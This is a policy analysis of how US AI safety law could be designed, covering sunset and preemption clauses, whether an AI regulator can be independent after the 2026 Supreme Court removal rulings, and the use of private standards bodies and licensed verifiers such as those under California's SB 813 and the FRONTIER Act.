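- **January 30, 2026:** It lapsed again.
- **February 3, 2026:** A spending law renewed it until September 30.
- **September 2026:** The House approved an extension to December 11, according to Alger (2026), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*.

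The 2025 lapse seems to have done little damage. Computer Weekly judged that it had a limited effect on how much information companies shared. The February renewal was also retroactive to the original expiry date, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, so companies that had kept sharing got their protection back.

However, they had no guarantee of that at the time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warned that repeated short renewals and lapses make it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the law. During the first extension, Cybersecurity Dive observed that companies that had stopped sharing might not start again with another expiry date so close. A House committee and senators of both parties already supported a ten-year renewal. Senator Paul, who by then chaired the Senate committee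 responsible for the law, was again one obstacle.

AI developers could face the same uncertainty under a law that protected them when they told each other about dangerous model behavior. Every few months, their lawyers would have to decide whether it was still legally safe to share this information.

### The three-year block on state AI laws

The Great American AI Act draft had two important three-year limits, one on its block on state laws and one on independent safety audits. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions the first but not the second, which appears in the bill text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft would also have extended the cyber-sharing law to 2035.

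The block would have applied to state laws "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model, but not to laws on how people use AI. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that "development" included training a model and deciding whether it was safe enough to deploy. He expects that courts would have looked at what a state law did in practice, however lawmakers described it. The block would then have covered not only the AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, but almost certainly a Texas law against developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes, and perhaps many state laws protecting children who use chatbots.

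The section on audits also protected the auditors from most lawsuits, so its expiry would have ended an exemption as well as a duty.

| Provision | If Congress did nothing for three years | Who would gain from the lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Block on state laws about AI development | States could regulate development again | Supporters of state regulation |
| Audits of large developers | Developers would no longer need federally licensed auditors | Developers that dislike being audited |
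| Auditors' protection from lawsuits | Auditors would lose protection for new work | People harmed by a model after a careless audit |

The audit system would have had only about two years to show whether it worked, because large developers had up to a year to hire a licensed auditor before needing a new audit every six months. A prospective auditor would have had to get a license and recruit scarce experts for a market that might soon disappear. With few established auditors, few people would have had jobs that gave them a reason to lobby for the law's renewal.

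#### The day the block ended

If Congress had enacted the draft in January 2027, California, New York and Illinois could probably have begun enforcing their existing AI safety laws again in January 2030 without repassing them. Federal preemption normally suspends a state law without repealing it. In *In re Rahrer* (1891), the Supreme Court held that Kansas didn't have to pass its alcohol ban again after Congress removed a federal barrier to enforcing it.

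Those laws would have been written for the models of 2025 and 2026. Bullock is more worried about the stronger laws that states would otherwise have passed in 2027, 2028 and 2029. A state might have tried to pass one during the block and delay its start until the block ended, as some states did with their abortion bans. But the draft would have stopped states from "establishing" such laws as well as enforcing them, so developers could have argued that even a delayed law was invalid.

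Federal audits would have ended on the same day. Illinois's own audit requirement would have come back, but Bullock doubts the state has the resources to run a technically complex auditing program for companies based elsewhere. For a while, developers might have faced old state laws and no effective audits.

Congress would have seen this coming. Safety advocates would have wanted to renew the audits and developers the block, and since both would have expired on the same date, the obvious deal would have been to renew both. The block's expiry date would then have protected states less than it appeared to, because their allies in Congress would have had to give up the audits to let the block lapse.

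#### Do temporary blocks become permanent?

In October 1998 Congress banned new state taxes on internet access for three years. Gersen quotes a senator who, five years later, called it a "supposedly temporary law". Congress let the ban lapse more than once but kept bringing it back, and made it permanent in 2016. In 1996 Congress also barred states from passing stricter rules on several aspects of credit reporting. That ban was due to expire on January 1, 2004, but Congress removed the end date in December 2003.

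Two examples are too few to establish how often this happens, and Congress does let some benefits expire, such as a tax break for employer-provided legal services that it declined to extend in 1992. But both bans on state law lasted for a similar reason. Internet providers and lenders knew exactly what they would lose if the bans expired, while the people state laws might have helped were scattered and mostly unaware of the deadline.

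AI developers would have the same advantage but face more opposition. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a much broader block on state AI laws from a budget bill, after its supporters had offered to shorten it from ten years to five. Few voters would campaign for a tax on their internet access, but parents and unions do campaign for state AI laws. An AI block would therefore be less certain to be renewed than the internet example suggests, especially since its opponents would only need to prevent a vote.

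Only parts of the draft have been carried into a new bill. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported in July that the FRONTIER Act had taken up the draft's audits and transparency reports. Anyone negotiating that bill could ask for the duties and any block to end on different dates.

### Designs that make a lapse less harmful

A safety duty could stay in force until a new rule replaces it. If the replacement has to be an act of Congress, the duty is the same as a permanent law, since Congress can always replace a statute. The condition matters more when an agency writes the replacement. For example, an interim testing rule could last until the agency's own standard took effect, so the interim rule would stay in force if the agency was slow.

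The same idea works in reverse for a block on state laws, which could begin only when federal audits began and end whenever they stopped. Developers that wanted protection from state law would then have a reason to keep the federal audits going. The block should depend on audits taking place, because a president could stop licensing auditors while the statute remained in force.

The federal bankruptcy law of 1800 was due to last five years and then until the end of the next session of Congress, so it could not expire while members were away. It also allowed cases already under way to continue after the expiry date. An AI law could do the same for investigations and for models already released, much as nuclear insurance keeps covering existing reactors.

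The provisions could expire on different dates. If the block on state laws ended a year before the audits, Congress would have to consider renewing the block without the threat of losing the audits the same day. Staggered dates would also prevent one deadlock from ending every provision at once. But each provision would need its own vote, without the compromises that sometimes get a combined bill passed.

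The choice of expiry date also affects the risk of a lapse. The cyber-sharing law expired at the end of the federal budget year, when Congress is most likely to be fighting over a shutdown. But Congress also renewed the law through spending bills, so a date further from the budget deadline might have made a lapse less likely, or it might have left no spending bill to attach a renewal to.

**Requiring a vote.** In 1979 Senator Edward Kennedy proposed reviewing groups of agencies on a fixed schedule. If a committee did not act on the president's recommendations within a year, they would go to the floor of each chamber automatically. Congress never adopted such a general system, but it has used similar procedures elsewhere. *Dynamic Legislation* (Kysar 2019) describes devices that make policy easier to change by removing obstacles such as the filibuster. A guaranteed vote would probably have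 saved the chemical security program, whose extension failed because one senator objected to a faster procedure for passing it.

But each chamber can change or ignore its own procedures. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires both chambers to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency the president has declared, and for decades they mostly did not. If Congress skips a compulsory vote on an AI testing duty, the duty survives only if it has no expiry date. A block on state laws should have an expiry date, so that power returns to the states if Congress skips the vote.

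## Can an AI regulator be made as independent as a central bank?

Triggers and expiry dates can settle when an AI safety law applies, but somebody still has to judge whether a particular model is dangerous. Most rich countries leave the equivalent judgment about interest rates to a central bank that politicians can't easily control. An AI regulator would need similar protection to hold back a model that the White House wanted released. Two US Supreme Court rulings on June 29, 2026 made that protection nearly impossible for an agency that can block models, though perhaps not for one that only tests them.

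### What keeps a central bank independent

The US Federal Reserve has five main protections, and an AI regulator could copy some of them.

| Feature | What it does for the Federal Reserve | Could a US AI regulator have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Long, staggered terms | No president can quickly replace the whole board | Yes, but a term means little if the president can end it early |
| For-cause protection | Governors can't lose their jobs over an unpopular decision | Almost certainly not, if the regulator can block models |
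| Its own income | Congress can't punish the bank by cutting its budget | Yes, from fees on developers |
| Narrow mandate | The bank makes fewer enemies, and outsiders notice if it strays | Yes, by listing a few catastrophic risks |
| Measurable target | The public can see whether the bank is doing its job | Only with crude substitutes |

The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve 14-year terms, and one term ends every two years. If every governor served a full term, a president would fill two seats in four years and would need a second term to appoint a majority. This schedule depends on for-cause protection, which allows dismissal only for stated reasons such as misconduct. Without it, a president could dismiss governors before their terms ended.

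The Federal Reserve earns interest on the bonds it holds, so it doesn't have to ask Congress for money. Congress gave similar protections to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010: a director with a five-year term, protection from being fired without cause, and funding from the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court struck down the protection from firing in 2020 but upheld the funding in 2024. Guaranteed funding only helps a regulator if its leaders want to spend it, however. In February 2025 President Trump fired the director, and the acting replacement told the staff to stop most of their work and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

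The hardest feature of a central bank to copy is its measurable target. A governor who wants higher interest rates just before an election can point to the inflation figure, but AI safety has no such index. Congress could set targets for the regulator's own work, such as the share of deliberately dangerous test models that its evaluators catch, or the number of days they take to reach a decision. Those figures would help expose an incompetent regulator, but they wouldn't measure how much risk remained.

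### Does independence lower inflation?

In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988. They averaged two existing indexes of central bank independence, which were based on factors like who appointed the bank's leaders and whether the bank had to finance government deficits. New Zealand scored lowest, at 1, followed by Spain at 1.5, and their inflation averaged about 8% a year. Germany and Switzerland scored highest, at 4, and averaged about 3%. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, so countries with more independent banks seemed to have achieved lower inflation without harming either.

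Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti had published a larger study in 1992. They scored the central bank laws of up to 72 countries on 16 points, including the governor's job security, the bank's objectives, and the limits on its lending to the government. Greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of governors was a better predictor. Governors' average time in office ranged from 13 months in Argentina to 33 years in Iceland. Cukierman and Webb later counted how often a governor lost the job within six months of a political change, which also helped predict inflation in developing countries.

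These are correlations. A country whose voters hate inflation might both set up an independent bank and keep inflation low, without the bank's independence causing the low inflation. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in 1997 that independence mattered little once they accounted for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade. But Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan combined 59 studies in 2010 and found that, although journals had favored positive results, a real effect remained after they corrected for this. Independence probably helps, but less than the early studies suggested, and only where governments respect it in practice.

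### Who would defend the regulator?

The economist Adam Posen made the most damaging objection in the 1990s. He argued that central banks stay independent only where a powerful group, usually the financial industry, wants low inflation and will defend the bank. He built an index of how well each country's financial industry could resist inflation, using features such as how the country regulated its banks and whether it had a federal government. The index predicted both independence and low inflation, and once he accounted for it, legal independence explained little about inflation. The index is rough because it measures whether bankers were well placed to lobby, not whether they did.

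Turkey's central bank gained legal independence in 2001, but President Erdoğan removed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021, even though investors sold the Turkish currency after each dismissal. The bank then cut interest rates while prices were rising, and official inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Energy prices and the war in Ukraine contributed, but no other large economy in Europe had inflation close to that.

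In the United States, the central bank's defenders have done better so far. On April 21, 2025, stocks, government bonds and the dollar all fell as President Trump attacked the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell. The next day Trump said he had no intention of firing him. In January 2026, after the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Powell, Republican senator Thom Tillis said he would oppose any Federal Reserve nominee until the matter was resolved. By contrast, markets hardly reacted when Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in March 2025.

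An AI regulator would have less dependable defenders than a central bank has. The best-organized group with an interest in its work would be the frontier developers, whose models it might block. They have a reason to prefer a predictable agency to another improvised intervention like the export controls of June 2026. They would probably defend the regulator against a president who was using it to punish a company, but not against one who was telling it to approve everything. Axios reports that critics also worry that big developers will shape the rules to keep out startups, which can't afford a complicated certification process. The developers would then support the agency because it protected them from competition, not because it made AI safer.

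### The two rulings of June 2026

Trump's letters firing FTC commissioners Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya said that keeping them on would be inconsistent with the administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of anything. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, had upheld that limit. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices overruled the precedent and held the limit unconstitutional. They reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president and be removable at will.

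The majority found that the FTC exercises executive power in three ways: it writes rules with the force of law, investigates businesses and rules on violations in-house, and sues on the government's behalf. More generally, the majority said, an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. The dissenting justices listed other agencies whose leaders the president could now dismiss, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The commission licenses reactors and is perhaps the closest existing model for an agency that licenses dangerous AI. Trump had already fired one of its commissioners in June 2025.

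The second case concerned Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038. In August 2025 a housing official accused her of mortgage fraud, which she denies, and Trump announced days later that he had fired her. No president had tried to fire a governor in the bank's 111-year history. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices let her stay in office while she contests the dismissal. They decided several points that make a governor expensive to remove:

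- Courts can review whether the president had a good enough reason.
- The threshold is substantial, and depends partly on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to the governor's job.
- The president must first explain the evidence and give the governor a chance to respond, though an exchange of documents may be enough.
- A court can keep the governor in office until the case is over.

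This was an interim ruling about whether to suspend a lower court's order. Trump can try again to fire the governor using the proper procedure, and nobody has yet established the facts about the mortgages. Mueller (2026) still described the ruling as a crucial blow to the president's campaign against the bank in *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor*.

The majority said the Federal Reserve could keep a protection that the FTC had just lost because it follows in the tradition of the two early national banks, chartered in 1791 and 1816, whose directors did not answer to the president. That tradition is not a very reassuring guide to how long independence lasts. The directors had job security, but Congress let the first bank's charter expire in 1811, and President Jackson vetoed an extension for the second in 1832.

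Only two justices, John Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh, were in the majority in both cases. The Court's three liberals would have protected the FTC as well, and the other four conservatives dissented in *Cook*, although only Clarence Thomas argued that the bank's protection was unconstitutional. Kavanaugh wrote separately that he would not risk destabilizing the economy by leaving the bank's status in doubt. Even the administration had declined to challenge the protection itself. This fits Posen's argument, since the agency with the strongest defenders kept its independence the same day the others lost theirs. But the justices gave history as their reason, and an AI agency lacks both that history and those defenders.

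### A federal agency that can block models

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same month as the rulings, set out the best-known plan for such an agency. He compares frontier models to airplanes, which need technical approval before they can fly passengers. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the tests showed unacceptable danger, the government could block or reverse the release. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations authorized by the government.

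Under the proposal summarized in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but only if the developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Fines would rise with the company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. Anthropic would accept Congress overriding state law only if the federal law were at least this strong.

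Amodei wants the blocking power limited to the four risks, with protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. The aviation model doesn't provide that protection. The Federal Aviation Administration is part of the Department of Transportation, and the president can dismiss its head at any time. The last administrator appointed by President Biden left on the day Trump took office, about 15 months into a five-year term. The agency has kept its reputation for safety mainly because passengers, pilots and airlines all suffer when planes crash.

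Congress would have trouble making the AI agency more independent than that. When an agency orders a private company not to release a model, it acts under a mandate from Congress, and by the reasoning in *Slaughter* that is plainly executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court might allow other exceptions where the founding generation had set up something comparable, but there was no independent regulator of dangerous machines in 1791. Congress can't give the job to the Federal Reserve either, because a footnote in *Cook* warns against assigning the bank powers only loosely connected to monetary policy. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* points out that Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether even the bank's existing regulatory powers were closely enough connected to it.

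If Congress created a protected AI agency anyway, a court could remove its leaders' protection and leave the president in control of strong powers that Congress meant to keep independent. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Court did not decide what happens to the FTC's other powers now that the protection has gone. But the majority observed that in earlier cases the Court had struck out only the protection and left the rest of the law in place. Congress could guard against this risk with a fallback clause. For example, the clause could require the agency to get a judge's approval to block a model for more than 30 days if a court removed its leaders' protection.

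#### Substitutes for job security

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists tools Congress still has. Congress can require Senate approval of the agency's leaders, a minimum number of members present before the agency acts, or more than a simple majority for important decisions. On a board where the president's party holds three of five seats, a four-vote rule would mean that decisions need at least one vote from the other party.

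The effect of these rules depends on what happens when the board lacks the votes to act. Suppose a five-member AI board needs four votes to block a model. If the president fires the two members from the other party, the remaining three can't block anything. If the board instead needs four votes to approve a release, the same firings stop every release until the Senate confirms replacements, so developers would press the president to fill the seats. This second version resembles the hazardous-waste hammer and shares its weakness, which is that developers could also press Congress to suspend the rule. The second version would also let two stubborn members hold up a safe model.

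Courts would protect developers from an overzealous regulator much better than they would protect the public from one that yields to politicians. A developer whose model the agency had blocked could sue, and a judge could throw out a decision that was arbitrary or ignored the evidence. But if the agency approved a dangerous model under pressure from the White House, hardly anyone could sue until the model hurt somebody. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have also presumed that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law.

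Congress might be able to protect an official below the agency's head from dismissal. The Court had earlier allowed limits on firing some "inferior officers", who work under an agency's head and have limited duties, and *Slaughter* did not settle whether such limits are still allowed. Congress could say that the chief tester at an AI agency may be fired only for misconduct. The agency's head could still ignore the test results, but they would already be on record, and they would also be public if the law required immediate publication.

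The main bills before Congress don't attempt independence. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three of them in December:

- The **SAFE AI Act**, a bipartisan draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release.
- The **MONITOR Act** would require a license before any advanced model's release.
- The revised **FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards.

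All three bills would put the new regulator inside the Commerce Department, whose head serves in the president's cabinet. After *Slaughter*, a separate commission would have offered little more legal protection. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so states could still act if the department didn't. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, but the secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. For much of the next Congress, the bill would therefore mainly give more discretion to one presidential appointee.

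### A body that only tests and reports

*Slaughter* leaves more room for an independent agency if it has no power over private companies. The majority accepted that the president need not control a body that exercises no executive power, and that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. It cited an earlier distinction between suing people, which is an executive function, and gathering information for legislators, which might not be.

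Congress could set up its own AI testing office, modeled on the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a single 15-year term and can't be fired by the president. The office would test models, publish the results, and advise Congress. But politicians could still abolish it. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995 to save about $22 million a year, even though members of both parties used its reports.

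Three kinds of power would put the testers' protection at risk:

1. **Demanding access.** If the office could fine a developer that refused to hand over a model, it would be enforcing the law. The Justice Department or state attorneys general would have to do that part, and the Justice Department takes orders from the president.
2. **Setting binding standards.** The office could recommend a pass mark, but a pass mark that developers had to meet would be a rule with the force of law.
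3. **Triggering a ban.** If a failed test automatically blocked a model, the office would probably be in the same position as the Comptroller General in *Bowsher v. Synar*, whose calculations forced the president to cut spending.

So Congress can create an AI agency that blocks models or one whose leaders the president can't fire, but probably not one agency with both features. An independent agency that only tests models and publishes warnings could still matter. Its warnings would help injured people prove that a developer knew about a danger, and would give insurers a reason to raise their prices. While the agency remained advisory, a state could go further and enforce its own ban on selling any model that failed the federal test, unless Congress had preempted such laws.

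OpenAI's plan resembles this arrangement, although its evaluator would be federal and not necessarily independent of the president. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that evaluation would be mandatory but the evaluator could not block a release. The institute adds that policymakers would still have to create most of what the system needs, including a definition of which models it covers and the organizations to assess them. A president has less reason to capture an evaluator that cannot block releases, but developers can also ignore it more easily, particularly when they most want to release a model.

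### States and other countries

*Slaughter* interprets the part of the US Constitution that concerns the president, so it doesn't stop states from protecting their own regulators against dismissal. California's constitution gives the members of its Public Utilities Commission staggered six-year terms. The governor appoints them, but only the legislature can remove them, and only for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption, by a two-thirds vote in each house.

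California's privacy agency is protected differently, because voters created it by ballot measure in 2020 and guaranteed it $10 million a year. The governor, the attorney general and leaders of the two legislative houses split the appointments to its five-member board, so no one politician controls a majority. The legislature can't amend a law that voters have passed unless the measure permits it or voters agree. An AI commission set up this way would be very hard to override within the state, but it could still be pressured. The privacy agency narrowed its draft rules on automated decisions in 2025, after lobbying by technology companies and a letter from Governor Newsom. Congress could also preempt the whole arrangement with a single federal law.

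Other countries have more freedom to create independent regulators, but have mostly not used it for frontier AI. The UK's AI Security Institute has some of the most capable testers in any government, but it is part of a government department, relies on developers to give it access voluntarily, and cannot block a release. Parliament could make it a statutory regulator with protected leaders, but ministers could still apply informal pressure. In January 2025 the chair of Britain's competition authority, which is independent by law, stepped down after ministers decided he was not doing enough for economic growth. A former head of Amazon's UK business replaced him as interim chair.

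The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office does the technical work, but it is a department of the Commission, not a separate agency. The Commission also negotiates trade with Washington and wants Europe to build its own AI industry, and it could avoid a strict decision about an American model for either reason.

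Europe also has its own legal obstacle, a 1958 judgment called *Meroni* that bars EU institutions from handing broad discretion to outside bodies. The EU's Court of Justice relaxed this in 2014 for a financial regulator whose powers were narrow and well defined. A separate AI agency might therefore be lawful if it applied precise criteria, but not if it used its own judgment to decide which models were too dangerous. The European Central Bank avoids the problem because its powers come from the EU treaties.

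A court ruling can come too late to restore a protected official, as it did in Hungary. In 2012 the government ended its data protection supervisor's term almost three years early by replacing the office with a new one. EU law requires such supervisors to be completely independent, and in 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken that law. By then the successor had been in the job for more than two years, and the former supervisor did not get it back. If a government removed an AI regulator to get one model released, a ruling two years later would come too late to stop the release. The power to keep an official in office during the case, which the US Supreme Court approved for Cook, would be more useful than a final victory.

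### Should unelected officials have this power?

The majority in *Slaughter* gave a democratic reason for its ruling as well as a historical one. When an official answers to the president, voters know whom to blame for a bad decision and can vote that person out. Independent commissions make this less clear. The justices added that commissions outside the president's control usually end up paying more attention to Congress, so they are not really free of politics. The objection is stronger for an AI regulator, because a few experts could hold back a product that hundreds of millions of people wanted, or delay a model that the military thought it needed, and nobody could remove them for it.

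The usual reply is that elected politicians set the goal and the experts only decide how to reach it. In many countries, parliament or the finance minister chooses the inflation target and the central bank chooses the interest rate. Congress could likewise limit how much help with biological weapons an AI model may give, and leave the agency to measure whether a model exceeded that limit. This division works only to the extent that politicians can state the goal precisely. If Congress told the agency to block "unacceptable" risks, the experts would be choosing the goal too.

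Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed a stricter test in his 2018 book *Unelected Power*. A legislature should insulate an agency only if it can specify the goal, the public's preferences are fairly stable, politicians would otherwise be tempted to abandon the goal, the agency's tools can be expected to work, and the agency would not have to make big choices about values or about who wins and loses. AI regulation clearly meets the condition about political temptation. A broad mandate to keep AI safe fails most of the others, since people disagree about how much risk to accept and nobody knows how well the tests work. A rule against releasing models that help amateurs make biological weapons comes much closer to meeting them, because few voters want such models on the market and a laboratory can at least try to measure how much a model helps. The case for independence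 is therefore good for a small part of AI policy and poor for the rest, including the pace of AI development, which would affect jobs, military power and the fortunes of companies.

A legislature can also let elected leaders overrule the experts, as long as they do it openly. Since 1967 Canada's finance minister has been able to order the central bank to follow a particular policy, but the order must be written, specific and public. No minister has ever issued one. Congress could similarly require a president to publish a signed order, along with the test results, before overruling an AI regulator's decision to block a model. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies carry out their work, though a rule aimed at the president would be easier to challenge. The president could still fire the regulator and appoint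 someone more agreeable, but the replacement would have to approve the model after the public had learned that it failed the test.

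## Can private bodies set and check safety standards?

The president can dismiss the head of a federal agency that blocks AI models, but can't dismiss the heads of a private standards committee or an auditing firm. Private bodies can also pay for scarce expertise. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. Proposals to use private bodies follow three designs.

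| | Consensus standards | Competing verifiers | Supervised industry body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Committees of experts, many of them from industry | Government sets the goal, and each verifier proposes its own methods | The body's staff and board, with a government agency's approval |
| Who pays | Mostly companies, through their employees' time | The developer under review | The whole industry, through fees or a levy |
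| Who checks | Nobody, or a certifier that the company hires | A licensed verifier that the developer chooses | The body's own examiners |
| What gives the result force | Contracts, customers, courts, or a law that refers to the standard | A duty to hire a verifier, or a legal reward for hiring one | Compulsory membership, with penalties for breaking the rules |

### Consensus standards

A consensus standard is a technical document that companies, researchers and other experts agree on in committee. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes such standards worldwide, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the groups that write them in the United States. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how a company should manage AI, for example by assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. A company can pay a certifier to confirm that it follows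 the standard, but the standard doesn't limit a model's capabilities.

The technology industry likes this design. TechNet, an industry lobby, urged California to build on the work of ISO and ANSI instead of creating new organizations, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A year later, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven-member state commission could match standards bodies, which can draw on thousands of specialists over many years. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the Chamber's letter.

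If a safety standard takes many years to write, several generations of AI models will come out in that time. The European Union has already postponed its rules on high-risk AI because the technical standards were late. A committee that works by consensus will also struggle to adopt a rule that one large developer strongly opposes.

Companies can ignore a voluntary standard when it becomes inconvenient. North American electric utilities relied on voluntary reliability standards for decades. In August 2003 a failure that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people, and investigators found that companies had violated several standards. Congress made reliability standards mandatory in 2005, under an industry body that a federal commission supervises.

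A consensus standard can gain some force without a regulator. A business can require its AI supplier to follow one, and a jury in a negligence case can consider why a developer didn't. California's SB 53 also makes large developers explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices into their safety frameworks, though it doesn't tell them which standards to follow.

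Standards committees don't yet have much to put in a standard for catastrophic risks. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) say there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Models outgrow the tests, nobody reports the uncertainty in the results, and a certificate may not hold after the model's next update. They would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one test result. They would also have companies pay for shared testing tools but not for writing the specifications. Keeping industry money out of the writing would make the standards harder to capture, but that work would need other funding.

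### Verifiers that compete for business

In April 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set the desired result, and developers would have to buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators, which would compete to find better ways of achieving it. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, argued for a voluntary version called private governance. Participating developers that met a standard would get a safe harbor, meaning protection from some lawsuits. Weil recounts that a nonprofit called Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation.

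#### What California enacted

Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, but the final law does almost none of what the first version proposed. The March 2025 version would have had the state attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, nobody would have been liable unless they had acted intentionally.

The Senate committee's staff gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not have sued the company or the software's developer. The certifier would have risked losing only its designation. Fathom told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organizations likely to qualify as certifiers.

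In April 2025 SB 813's author agreed to replace the shield with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. By January 2026 the bill was mainly about creating a state commission on AI standards. Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed, but the Assembly was still considering it. The legislature gave final approval on August 30, and Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 9.

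The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, contains neither the shield nor the commission:

- The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), and procedures for suspending them.
- No developer has to hire one.
- An IVO can accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result.
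- In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

The last provision probably changes little. When the bill still had its shield, the state's trial lawyers objected that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary and the law the first of its kind, though Connecticut had enacted a similar scheme that spring. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

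California will therefore approve verifiers without requiring anyone to use them. Illinois has done roughly the opposite with SB 315, which requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year and requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". California business groups say such standards barely exist for AI. If California's agency does its job well, developers could meet the Illinois requirement by hiring a California-approved verifier, without any action by Congress.

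#### Connecticut's pilot and the FRONTIER Act

Connecticut's pilot lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. An outside institute will evaluate the results, according to a bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Weil says certification will help a company in court but not fully shield it. The pilot could provide evidence on whether verifiers are lenient with the companies that pay them, but it will reveal less about catastrophic risks, which state privacy and consumer laws mostly don't address.

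The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make verification compulsory for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed IVO of its choice. According to King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, the IVO would send a report every six months to both the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. King also notes that a research company with no revenue could spend far more than $10 billion and still fall outside this tier.

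The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines acceptable precautions as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Read literally, this is a weaker test than negligence. Suppose a model would bring $300 billion of benefits and $100 billion of expected harm, and a $1 billion precaution would halve the harm. A court could easily find it negligent to omit that precaution, but the developer would meet the bill's definition without it. Safety auditors applying the definition would also have to estimate a model's benefits, which is partly a political judgment.

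The rules on losing a license are better. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give an IVO a good reason to put its criticisms in writing. But only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, and only if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

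The bill's original block on new state laws is gone from the revised version, which would leave stronger state laws in place.

#### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Weil objects that developers will choose whichever verifier is easiest to satisfy. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, so a strict agency risked losing business to a competitor. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

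Letting developers shop for a verifier is a problem even if every verifier is honest. Suppose each verifier has a 20% chance of mistakenly approving a dangerous developer's safeguards, and their mistakes are independent. If the developer can privately consult three verifiers and hire one that approves, its chance of passing rises to about 49%.

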